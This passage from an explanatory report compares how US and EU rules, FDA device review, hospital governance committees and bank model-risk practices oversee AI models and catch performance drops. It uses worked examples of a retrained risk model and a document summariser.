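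A De Novo authorisation creates a new category, which later products can use as their comparison. The first company therefore does more work than later ones, and the controls the FDA sets for its product also apply to later products in the category.

### The quality system

The FDA also regulates how a maker works. Since February 2026, its Quality Management System Regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for device makers. The maker has to turn users' needs into written requirements, test the product against them, control its suppliers, and investigate complaints. FDA inspectors can visit to see whether it does.

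One requirement for the nodule software might be that it finds at least 90% of nodules larger than six millimetres. The maker first verifies that the software meets this requirement. It then validates the device, which in this setting means checking that the finished product meets its users' needs. The software could pass verification but fail validation, for example if its marks covered the part of the image that radiologists needed to see.

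Under this system, device makers have a legal duty to keep complaint files and correct recurring faults, a protection that buyers of other clinical AI often lack. Like any management system, it can produce paperwork without improving the device, so a hospital might ask what the maker changed after its last serious complaint.

### Planned changes

The FDA traditionally reviews a device at one point in time and expects a new submission for significant changes. This suits hip implants better than software that its maker wants to retrain every few months. Since 2022, the law has allowed a maker to include a predetermined change control plan in its original submission. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out the changes it covers without a new submission. In its final guidance on such plans for AI devices, from August 2025, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, the method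 for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

The company with the nodule software might plan to retrain it on scans from new scanner models. Its plan could require each new version to find at least 90% of the nodules in a fixed set of scans, make no more than two false marks per scan, and meet both limits for each scanner brand.

| Proposed update | Allowed under the plan? |
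|---|---|
| Retrained on scans from a new scanner; finds 93% of nodules with 1.6 false marks per scan | Yes |
| Retrained in the same way; finds 88% | No, because it misses the 90% limit |
| Now also estimates whether each nodule is cancerous | No, because this is a new intended use |
| Now also reads children's scans | No, because the plan and the tests cover only adults |

Comparing every version with the original prevents small declines from adding up across updates. If the plan instead allowed each version to find up to one percentage point fewer nodules than the version before, five updates could lower the share of nodules the software finds from 92% to 87% without breaking the plan. The maker also needs fresh test scans from time to time, because developers who tune each version against the same set will eventually overfit to it.

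A hospital with such a device may be using a version that no regulator has examined individually. It should ask for the change plan before buying, and for notice and test results with each update. The FDA intends to publish a separate final guidance on change plans for all devices, and has put it on the priority list in its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*.

### Duties after sale

After launch, a maker must report adverse events to the FDA, along with corrections and removals made to reduce a health risk. The FDA can also attach monitoring conditions to a particular device, but no general rule requires the maker of an AI device to keep measuring its accuracy.

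In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported that industry groups opposed universal requirements. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, said the quality system already provided "robust mechanisms" for surveillance and that duplicate rules could undermine safety and innovation. Hospitals said monitoring was the manufacturers' job. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices*, the American Hospital Association argued that existing frameworks don't yet fully account for bias, invented content and drift.

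AdvaMed is right that a single method wouldn't suit every device. Its confidence in the existing system is less convincing, because that system depends heavily on complaints, and some of the worst AI errors never lead to one. If the nodule software gradually misses more cancers, each radiologist will see only an ordinary scan with no marks on it. Someone would have to compare the software's results with later diagnoses to find the fault.

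Congress gave the FDA 90 days from the passage of its 2026 funding to report on any changes in the law it would need to oversee AI devices in use, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a similar but broader recommendation in 2024.

### The unfinished lifecycle guidance

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), issued on 7 January and still a draft, is the most complete account of what the agency would like to see. It recommends that makers submit information about their device's data, model, tests, user interface, security and monitoring plans. It also recommends that makers collect evidence on whether a device benefits different groups of patients similarly.

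The draft is marked "Not for Implementation", and even a final version would contain only recommendations. The FDA put the final version on its fiscal 2026 B-list of lower-priority documents. That fiscal year ended on 30 September, and the agency does not appear to have finalised the guidance by early December.

The American Medical Association urged the FDA to finish its draft guidance, largely because doctors would get better labels and clearer performance data, according to *Industry groups call for changes to FDA's guidance* from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory specialists. Another group objected that the draft encourages monitoring after sale but doesn't require it.

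The draft includes an example of a model card that makers could publish with their devices. Because of the delay, buyers don't yet have this source of information, and they are about to lose another. Federal rules will stop requiring model cards for predictive tools in health records on 28 December, when HTI-5 takes effect.

### The 2026 paper on generative devices

The FDA does not appear to have authorised any generative device by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and MedTech Dive reported in September that there were still none on the market. In March, the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. That status gives a maker closer contact with reviewers, but the product still needs authorisation.

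On 18 August, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance, proposes no policy change, and leaves open whether the FDA has the legal power to do what it discusses. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) counts 26 questions for the public in the paper.

The FDA has usually relied on makers testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency now acknowledges a generative device may have too many possible inputs for this to be practical. Testers of any chatbot face the same difficulty.

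#### Two axes of risk

The FDA suggests judging a function's risk on two axes. The first is what the function does and how independently it does it. The second is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring list four positions on the first axis. The examples below come from the firm's summary, except the third, which is invented.

| Activity | Example |
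|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Gives a patient's risk of a future heart attack or stroke |
| Directs action | Strongly urges a patient to seek emergency care |
| Acts under a professional's supervision | Prepares a prescription that a doctor has to approve |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat |

The second axis can matter more than the first. Even with similar supervision, ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke, which can cause fatal bleeding, is riskier than prescribing antibiotics for strep throat. The FDA is also considering placing laboratory tests, measurements and signal processing higher on this axis because, although they only provide information, users often can't check the results for themselves.

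Makers can't avoid a higher rating just by choosing softer words. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output can become more directive as it gets more specific or personal, even without words such as "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't necessarily change this. A long conversation can also drift from information to advice, so the FDA is considering risk over whole conversations.

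Lenz compares the two axes to how makers usually assess device risk, by the probability and severity of harm. The comparison is helpful, but supervision reduces the probability only if the supervisor catches mistakes. Suppose a supervised device gets 2% of 10,000 prescriptions wrong and doctors catch 80% of the errors. Forty wrong prescriptions would still reach patients, compared with 20 from a device that acts alone and gets 0.2% wrong. The supervised device would sit lower on the axis but do more harm, so the FDA would also need to ask for measured error rates.

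#### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering testing AI devices in a way that resembles how doctors qualify, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) first reported. In the first phase, benchmarking, the maker would test the device's clinical knowledge, reasoning, safety behaviour and communication on standard cases, somewhat like a board exam. The second phase, clinical confirmation, would resemble supervised practice. The maker could use old patient records, silent running (where the device's output doesn't affect care), actors playing patients, or clinicians' review of real cases. The riskiest devices might need a randomised trial.

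The device maker would test the finished product and not just the underlying language model. The FDA may still need to know about that model, which often belongs to another company that wants to keep the details secret. The FDA therefore suggests that model developers could file information confidentially. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this to a maker of gel capsules telling the FDA what is in them without telling the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing the information would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective.

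The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmarks at intervals, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for drift. If clinicians reviewed 300 random conversations a month and found nothing dangerous, up to 1% of all conversations could still be dangerous, which is 500 a month for a device that has 50,000. Sampling alone would therefore be a poor substitute for testing before sale when a single bad answer could kill someone.

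### What the comments disagree about

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice by the October deadline, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Several of the disagreements predate the paper. In January 2025, Al-Faruque reported in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* that AdvaMed thought the FDA's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted new pathways.

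One dispute is over how much the axes should decide. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using them to plan tests and controls, but not to choose a device's class or route to market, which the law already governs. The Chamber also wants objective criteria and worked examples, since two makers could place the same product differently. It warns that if a small change of wording moved a product into another category and doubled the evidence its maker needed, companies would design products around the boundary instead of the risk.

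The Chamber also argues that a tool isn't riskier just because patients use it. Gathering questions for a patient's next appointment is different from telling the patient to change a dose. But the FDA has good reason for concern, because patients may not recognise a wrong answer and may have nobody nearby to correct it. Both sides could probably accept a test based on who can catch an error before it does harm.

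The Chamber's most useful point is that tests of a symptom checker should count both missed emergencies and unnecessary hospital referrals. Failing to send a patient with a heart attack to hospital is worse for that patient, but sending thousands of people there with indigestion fills emergency departments and delays care for others. A maker that tested only for missed emergencies could get a perfect result by sending everyone to hospital.

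The word "competency" is also in dispute. The Chamber prefers to test defined tasks, because a general label could lead people to think a device has human-like ability. Lenz doubts that the new terms add much, since benchmarking and clinical confirmation are essentially the verification and validation makers already do. Lenz's more basic objection is that the FDA doesn't discuss how makers should write requirements for a product whose outputs vary. Without those requirements, nobody can say what counts as passing. The Chamber and Lenz have the better case. Patients can learn something about a doctor from a passed exam partly because doctors who pass tend to share other abilities, which software that passes may not have.

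Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question how far the FDA's authority extends to devices that can perform a doctor's duties. US states license doctors, so a device that diagnoses and prescribes on its own might be regulated by both the FDA and the states, or by neither.

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for safety and performance because developers are best equipped to evaluate their tools. This argument is convincing for faults in the product, since a rural clinic can't examine a language model, but less so for faults that arise locally. Only the hospital knows that its nurses have started copying answers without reading them, or that a new laboratory system sends results in different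 units. A workable split would have the developer test and monitor the product and the hospital report outcomes and changes on its side.

Lenz notes that the FDA has offered other devices a similar trade between evidence before sale and monitoring after it, but in practice has been reluctant to go through with it.

### What hospitals do themselves

Hospitals rely on their own governance for AI outside device review, and for devices once they arrive. Large hospitals usually have a committee that includes doctors, nurses, and staff from information technology, legal, privacy and patient safety. A department that wants a new tool sends the committee a request. The committee decides how risky the tool is, asks for documents and tests, and then approves it, rejects it or allows a limited trial.

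The risk rating determines how much checking an AI system gets. A hypothetical hospital might approve a scheduling tool after a one-page review but require a sepsis model to run for three months without showing clinicians its output. Many generative tools fall between these two, such as software that drafts doctors' replies to patients. The committee could have clinicians grade 200 drafts before launch, then track how often doctors send drafts unchanged. If that share rises, the drafts might be getting better, or doctors might have stopped reading them. The hospital could help tell which by including a few drafts with deliberate errors and seeing whether doctors catch them.

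A committee needs the power to stop a tool. If the chief executive has already signed a five-year contract before the committee receives the request, it can do little more than advise on training. Hospitals can avoid this by making the committee's approval a condition of the purchase order.

They can also use the contract to get information that no law gives them:

| Contract term | Why the hospital needs it |
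|---|---|
| Notice of model updates, with test results, and the right to delay them | Its own tests apply only to the old version |
| Access to inputs, outputs and version numbers | It can't monitor the tool or investigate a failure without them |
| Prompt warning of faults found at other hospitals | The same fault may be present in its own copy |
| The right to publish its test results | Other buyers can learn from them |
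| The right to leave, without penalty, if accuracy falls below an agreed level | A poor result otherwise has no consequence for the vendor |

#### Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI

In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), both private bodies, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in healthcare. It is the closest thing to an American national standard for this work. The Joint Commission accredits more than 20,000 US healthcare organisations, and CHAI brings together hospitals, technology companies and others. They announced that practical playbooks and a voluntary certification would follow.

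The guidance has seven elements. A hospital should have a policy and people in charge of AI, protect patients' privacy and tell them when AI affects their care, and keep data secure. It should monitor its tools' quality, assess their risks and biases, and train its staff. It should also report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent body, so that other hospitals can learn from them.

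The guidance is voluntary, but hospital managers pay attention to it because of the Joint Commission's involvement. Hospitals can use the Commission's accreditation to show that they meet Medicare's conditions. The guidance recommends local checks both before purchase and after launch, which suits tools whose performance varies between sites.

But it sets no minimum accuracy for any type of tool, and a hospital could document all seven elements and still use a bad model. If certification becomes common, its value will depend on what the assessors ask to see. They could learn a lot by asking which tool the committee last rejected or withdrew, and by asking to see the results that led to the decision.

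#### Smaller hospitals

This kind of governance is much more common in large hospitals than in small ones. In the ONC's 2024 survey, 86% of hospitals that belonged to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals, and the small and independent hospitals that did use it were less likely to test it. According to 24x7, the American Hospital Association told the FDA that rural hospitals and safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor and uninsured patients, face particular resource barriers.

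Suppose a hospital has 30 AI tools and spends 25 hours a year checking each one. That is 750 hours, or about 40% of one person's working year. A hospital with 5,000 staff can easily spare this time. A rural hospital with 25 beds may have three IT staff, none of them a statistician, and it needs almost as many hours per tool because the work depends little on the hospital's size.

Some small hospitals get their record system through a larger neighbour, which may have already tested the AI in it. This saves effort, but the neighbour will have tested it on its own patients, so the small hospital should still ask for the test report and count its own alerts for a month.

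If the FDA or Congress moves more checking to after sale, small hospitals will be the least able to do their share. This is the best argument for making vendors do most of the monitoring. Vendors could run the same checks for hundreds of small hospitals at once and find rare faults that no single hospital has enough patients to detect.

### A separate regime for academic centres

Academic medical centres often build their own AI models. The FDA designed its reviews for companies that sell products, so they fit poorly with models that a hospital builds and uses only on its own wards. One proposal would regulate such models separately, with an outside body accrediting a centre's whole programme for building and testing AI instead of reviewing each model.

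Hospital laboratories offer a precedent for checking AI. A laboratory can design a test for its own use under federal rules that cover its staff, methods and quality control. Outside bodies also check its accuracy by sending it samples whose contents they already know. The FDA tried to bring these tests under device review in 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck down the rule in March 2025. The European Union similarly exempts devices that hospitals make for themselves, but only if the hospital has a suitable quality system and can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs.

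Supporters can argue that an academic centre has the data, the experts and daily contact with the users. It can correct a model within days, and it has no sales to protect. Many useful models serve only one clinic and would never justify the cost of an FDA submission.

The main objection is that a wrong answer is just as dangerous to a patient whoever wrote the software. The centre would also be judging its own work, and researchers whose careers depend on a model may be no more objective about it than a vendor. Companies could fairly complain that they have to meet a stricter standard for the same product. The regime wouldn't help hospitals that can't build models.

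"Its own patients" is also hard to define. A centre may own a dozen community hospitals, and a model's accuracy can vary widely within a single network, as it did for the first version of Epic's sepsis model across nine hospitals. A researcher might also pass the model to a colleague elsewhere or start a company to sell it.

The proposal is reasonable if accreditation covers only the sites where the centre has tested the model, and if outsiders check the centre's results as they do for laboratories. For each common type of model, these outsiders could send every accredited centre the same set of patient cases with known outcomes. Without such a check, the regime would mostly be an exemption for well-known hospitals.

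### Britain's AI Airlock

The MHRA, Britain's device regulator, has taken a more hands-on approach to the questions in the FDA's paper. In 2024 it launched the AI Airlock, a sandbox where companies test products under the regulator's supervision before the rules are settled. The MHRA chooses a few products that each raise a difficult regulatory question, and the companies work on that question with the regulator, the health service and other experts.

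The first round included Philips, with software that drafts the summary of a radiology report, and Newton's Tree, which was developing a way to monitor AI products in hospitals. The second round included the TORTUS note-taking software and the NHS tool for summarising hospital notes, both described in the section on testing generative systems.

The American consultation collected a far wider range of opinion, but the Airlock can find things that commenters wouldn't know. For example, TORTUS's safety features worked much better in simulated consultations than in real ones. A regulator that had read only the simulated results might have accepted them. The FDA will need to decide how much weight to give results from simulations.

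The Airlock doesn't approve products, so participating companies must still meet the normal requirements. It covers only a few companies that volunteered, whose products may be better than average, and takes a lot of the regulator's time per product. It is therefore a way to work out what the rules should require, and the MHRA still has to write those rules. In September 2025, the agency set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare.

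Officials from the FDA and Britain's MHRA discussed frameworks better suited to generative products at an industry conference in Boston in October, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. The FDA has said it hopes its approach will become a model for other regulators. That could happen sooner if it ran a few trials like the Airlock's on the questions its 500 commenters couldn't agree on, starting with how large a sample of real conversations a maker needs to review.

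## How the two sectors compare

A bank gathers its own evidence that a model works, while a hospital that buys an authorised device can start from evidence the maker gave the FDA. Much of the AI in hospitals never goes through device review, so it has its own column in this table of US rules as of early December 2026.

| | Predictive model in a large bank | AI that counts as a medical device | Other AI in a hospital |
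|---|---|---|---|
| Who must produce evidence | The bank, even for a model it buys, though the guidance isn't enforceable | The maker | Nobody in general, once the duty to supply model cards ends on 28 December |
| Who approves it before use | Usually only the bank itself | Usually the FDA, then the hospital | The hospital's committee, if it has one |
| Who challenges the developer | Validators, then internal audit | FDA reviewers, then any experts the hospital has | The hospital's committee |
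| What happens when the model changes | The bank decides how much to test again | The maker needs a new submission for a significant change, unless an authorised plan covers it | The vendor updates it as the contract allows |
| What someone must report after harm | No general duty to report a model's errors | The maker reports deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause them | No general duty; hospitals can report voluntarily |
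| Access to a vendor's model | Whatever the contract gives | The FDA sees a confidential file; the hospital sees a public summary and whatever the contract gives | Whatever the contract gives |
| What follows from non-compliance | Regulators don't criticise a bank for departing from the guidance, but can act on broken laws or unsafe practices | The FDA can act against the maker | Mostly contract disputes and lawsuits; nondiscrimination rules still apply |

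A large bank has staff who can check a model as often as they like. A device gets a more independent check, but mostly before sale. Which arrangement protects people better depends on the fault. If every copy of a product has a fault from the start, one good outside reviewer can stop it before it reaches anyone. But if the fault appears two years later at one site, because of a new laboratory system or a new kind of customer, only someone at that site is likely to find it.

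### One retrained model in a bank and a hospital

In this invented example, a vendor retrains a risk model and tests the old and new versions on 10,000 past cases, of which 1,000 ended badly. A bad ending is a loan default at the bank and a sudden deterioration at the hospital, where the model is an authorised device. The figures are the same for both institutions, and the old and new versions flag the same total number of people.

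| Age group | Bad endings | Old version flagged | New version flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and over | 900 | 630 (70%) | 702 (78%) |
| Under 30 | 100 | 70 (70%) | 55 (55%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 757 (76%) |

The vendor correctly announces that the model now catches 76% of cases, up from 70%, but the model has become much worse for people under 30.

#### In the bank

The vendor could see the fall in a few minutes by splitting its own test results by age, but the guidance on models applies to banks, not to their vendors.

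The bank's validators could find it next by running both versions on the bank's past loans and comparing age groups, unless the vendor hosts the model and switches versions without telling them. They might also treat the retraining as a minor change because it saves the bank money overall. If a missed default costs the bank $4,000 for a younger borrower and $10,000 for an older one, the new version would cost the bank $60,000 more on younger borrowers but save it $720,000 on older ones. That calculation leaves out the harm to the 15 additional young people who took on loans they couldn't repay.

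The new version flags fewer of the young people who will default. The staff who run fair-lending tests would probably miss this, since they mainly compare approvals and prices. Unless the new version also wrongly flags more young people who would repay, it will approve more young people, and the comparison will look better for them than before.

Outcomes analysis would reveal the problem after about a year, or somewhat sooner if the bank tracked missed first payments. But an analyst would have to look at the under-30s separately, because missed defaults would rise from 30 to 45 in that group while falling from 300 to 243 overall. An internal auditor or a bank examiner could notice that nobody had compared age groups, but neither would normally calculate the figures.

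#### In the hospital

If the maker has an authorised change plan, the outcome depends on the plan's limits. The maker could release the new version under a plan that requires the device to catch at least 70% of cases overall, but a plan that requires 65% in every age group would stop it before any hospital received it. Without a plan, the maker has to decide whether the retraining is significant enough for a new submission. An FDA reviewer would see the fall only if the maker filed a submission that gave results by age.

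The hospital's committee could run the new version silently beside the old one, but it might have too few patients to compare them reliably. If 20 patients under 30 deteriorate in a year, the old version should catch about 14 of them and the new one about 11, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of three.

Ward staff find out within hours or days whether a patient deteriorates, so a hospital can review every emergency and check whether an alert came first. But each missed patient would look like an ordinary miss, because the old version missed 30% of cases too. The maker can best see the pattern by sorting missed cases from all its hospitals by age.

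A bank has staff who are better able to detect a drop in an AI system's performance before an update launches, but it waits longer than a hospital for outcomes. A hospital may have too few outcomes to reveal the drop. In both sectors, someone has to split the results by group, and neither has a general rule requiring this for every update.

If the new version instead raised more false alarms about people under 30, ward nurses would notice them within days. The bank would refuse more young people who would have repaid, and its repayment data would never show these mistakes. Its best chance of catching the problem would be the fair-lending comparison, which would show the fall in approvals.

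### When the product is a summariser

Now suppose the product is a language model that condenses a long file into a one-page summary. A loan officer reads one before deciding on an application, and a nurse reads one at the start of a shift. The vendor switches to a newer model. The summaries improve on average, but they leave out important facts more often when a file contains translated documents.

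Several of the checks above do not apply to generative systems. The US guidance on bank models excludes them, and a tool that summarises patient charts may be exempt from device review because it counts as record-keeping. If it is exempt, it has no FDA-authorised change plan. The bank or hospital may not know that the system has changed.

Outcomes are also less useful here. A borrower's default doesn't show whether the summary left out a second mortgage, or whether the loan officer would have refused the loan if the summary had mentioned it, so the firm has to test the summaries themselves. Zhou counts an omission as an error if a competent expert would consider the missing fact necessary for the task.

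A tester could take 100 files with translated documents and 100 without, and have experts list five necessary facts in each file. Suppose the old version leaves out 25 of the 500 facts in each set (5%), while the new version leaves out 10 in the ordinary files (2%) and 40 in the translated ones (8%). If one file in ten contains translations, the overall omission rate falls from 5% to 2.6%, even though it rises in the files with translations.

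The bank is more likely to have someone who can design this test, and the OCC's framework for examiners gives it a reason to do so. In the hospital, the work falls to the committee, which may not have heard about the summariser if it came as a free feature of the record system. Both would do better to base the amount of testing on how people use the summary. A summary that replaces reading the file needs much more testing than one that helps staff find the right page.

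### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act covers AI in both sectors. It places most duties on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, and sells or uses it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system, has lighter duties. A firm can be both. Compact gives the example of SmartLoan, a fictional lender that builds its own credit model.

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness. A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that EU product law already requires an outside body to assess, as it does for many medical devices.

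Some hospital software that isn't a medical device can also be high-risk. In examples from the European Commission, a system that evaluates whether someone is eligible for preventive screening is high-risk. One that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude people. The classification therefore depends partly on how the software is used, which suits hospitals better than a classification based only on what the software analyses.

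#### The main duties

The provider must write technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and includes a plan for monitoring the system after sale. The system must keep logs automatically. *Article 26*, published online by the European Commission, requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That could be too short for a loan default that takes a year to appear, although banking rules may require a longer period.

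Deployers also have to follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor it. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. US hospitals have no comparable general duty for AI outside device review.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a link to the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that might affect later analysis of the causes. A deployer must inform the provider immediately, which draft guidance interprets as within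 24 hours, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

These deadlines help only if someone recognises an incident. In the retrained-model case, the 15-day period would not begin until someone had compared age groups.

#### How the Act joins existing rules

The AI Act preserves much of the difference between the sectors. The outside body that assesses a medical device under device law also checks it against the Act's requirements, whereas the provider of a credit model does the assessment itself. Biometric systems are the only ones listed in Annex III that can currently require an outside assessor.

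A bank that complies with EU financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the deployer's duty to monitor. This avoids duplicate work, but those rules weren't written to detect a fall in accuracy for one group of borrowers. A bank could therefore satisfy the duty with well-run committees and orderly minutes, without measuring its credit model's accuracy by group.

Incident reporting requirements also overlap. Device makers already report injuries under device law, so they report an incident under the AI Act only if it breaches laws that protect fundamental rights. The draft guidance treats financial firms similarly, and Mondaq's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance for Serious AI Incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what they would still have to report. These reports give European authorities a way, mostly unavailable to US regulators,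 to learn about discriminatory credit models.

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act to reduce some of this overlap. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) requires the Commission to specify where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that device makers can skip the matching duty in the Act.

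#### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The amendments also postponed the high-risk duties because, the EU said, technical standards and national authorities were not in place on time. The dates in this table come from the amending regulation.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify overlaps with device law and other product laws |
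| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices and other regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The article on serious incidents was not postponed, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives its start date as 2 August 2026. But the rules that define high-risk systems were postponed, so the duty to report them probably has little practical effect yet.

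Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a provider first sells a credit model in November 2027, it can keep selling it after December without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early, avoid improvements, and describe a retrained model as the same design. The amending regulation doesn't define when retraining counts as a significant change, so the vendor in the retrained-model case could argue that only the data had changed, even though the share of cases the model misses among people under 30 has risen from 30% to 45%.

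#### What the Act changes in the two cases

Firms often avoid comparing results by ethnicity or health because EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The amendments let deployers of high-risk systems, as well as providers, use these data to find and correct bias when no other data will do. They have to protect the data, keep them from other parties and delete them afterwards. The change removes one of the best excuses for not checking for bias, but the regulation states that it does not oblige deployers to check.

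The summariser's status depends mainly on the purposes its provider states in the instructions, technical documentation and advertising. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system with a broad purpose is high-risk as a whole if any of its stated functions is high-risk. A vendor that advertises its summariser for "customer letters, meeting notes and credit assessments" would bring the whole product under the strict rules. It could avoid this by removing "credit assessments" from its advertising, even if customers kept using the product for that purpose.

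A bank that turned a vendor's summariser into a credit assessment tool would become the tool's provider and take on a provider's duties. The vendor would have to give the bank documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. Most vendors of general products will probably add such a ban to their terms. The bank would then have a provider's duties without a right under this rule to the information it needs to meet them, so it should agree access in the contract before building anything.

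A provider can also decide that a system in one of the listed areas isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The provider must document that assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask for the assessment. New York's hiring law doesn't require such a record, which is partly why nobody could tell what a missing audit meant.

### What each sector could borrow

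No study appears to have measured whether banks or hospitals find faults in their AI sooner. Even research on validating agents rarely compares the two. The review by Mirto and colleagues illustrates its ideas with constructed cases from medical care, industry and transport, but none from finance. A fair test would install the same flawed update on test copies of systems at several banks and hospitals and time how long each took to find the fault. Until someone does this, the case for moving a practice from one sector to the other rests on how well it works where it is already used.

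Hospitals could use independent validators, as the bank does. Several hospitals could share a validation team to address the strongest objection, which is that a small rural hospital can't afford its own. In the earlier example, a hospital has 30 tools that each take 25 hours a year to check. Suppose 15 of those 25 hours go to work that is the same at every hospital. If 20 hospitals split that work, each needs about 320 hours a year instead of 750. The shared team would know less about each hospital, so the remaining ten hours per tool should go to local tests.

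Banks could borrow the change plan from device makers. Before a vendor retrains a credit model, the bank would write down the minimum accuracy it requires, overall and for each group, and would reject any version that fell short. The main objection is that a device maker's plan is binding because the FDA authorises it, while a bank could loosen its own plan whenever a profitable version failed. An economic shock might also make an old minimum unreasonable. The bank could allow changes to its minimums but require the validators' approval and a dated record for each change. An internal auditor could then check whether anyone had changed a minimum after seeing the results.

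Incident reporting would be harder to transfer. If banks reported model failures to a regulator, they could learn of faults that other banks had found in a vendor's product. But reports to the FDA often lack basic facts, and hardly anyone would report a wrongful refusal, because neither the applicant nor the bank usually knows that it was wrong. Published details could also help fraudsters. A confidential scheme limited to vendors' models would avoid some of these problems, especially if banks also reported how many decisions each model had made. It would mostly collect reports of visible faults, such as crashes and corrupted inputs, so banks would still need to look for wrongful refusals themselves.

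Banks might also benefit from a single outside review of models that many of them buy. If 200 small banks use the same model to predict loan defaults, few can examine it properly, and those that can will repeat one another's work. But banks might treat the review as proof that the model works for their own customers. Reviewers could reduce this risk by covering only what is the same at every bank, such as the code, training data and method, and by drawing no conclusion about the model's accuracy. Each bank would then still have to test the model on its own borrowers.
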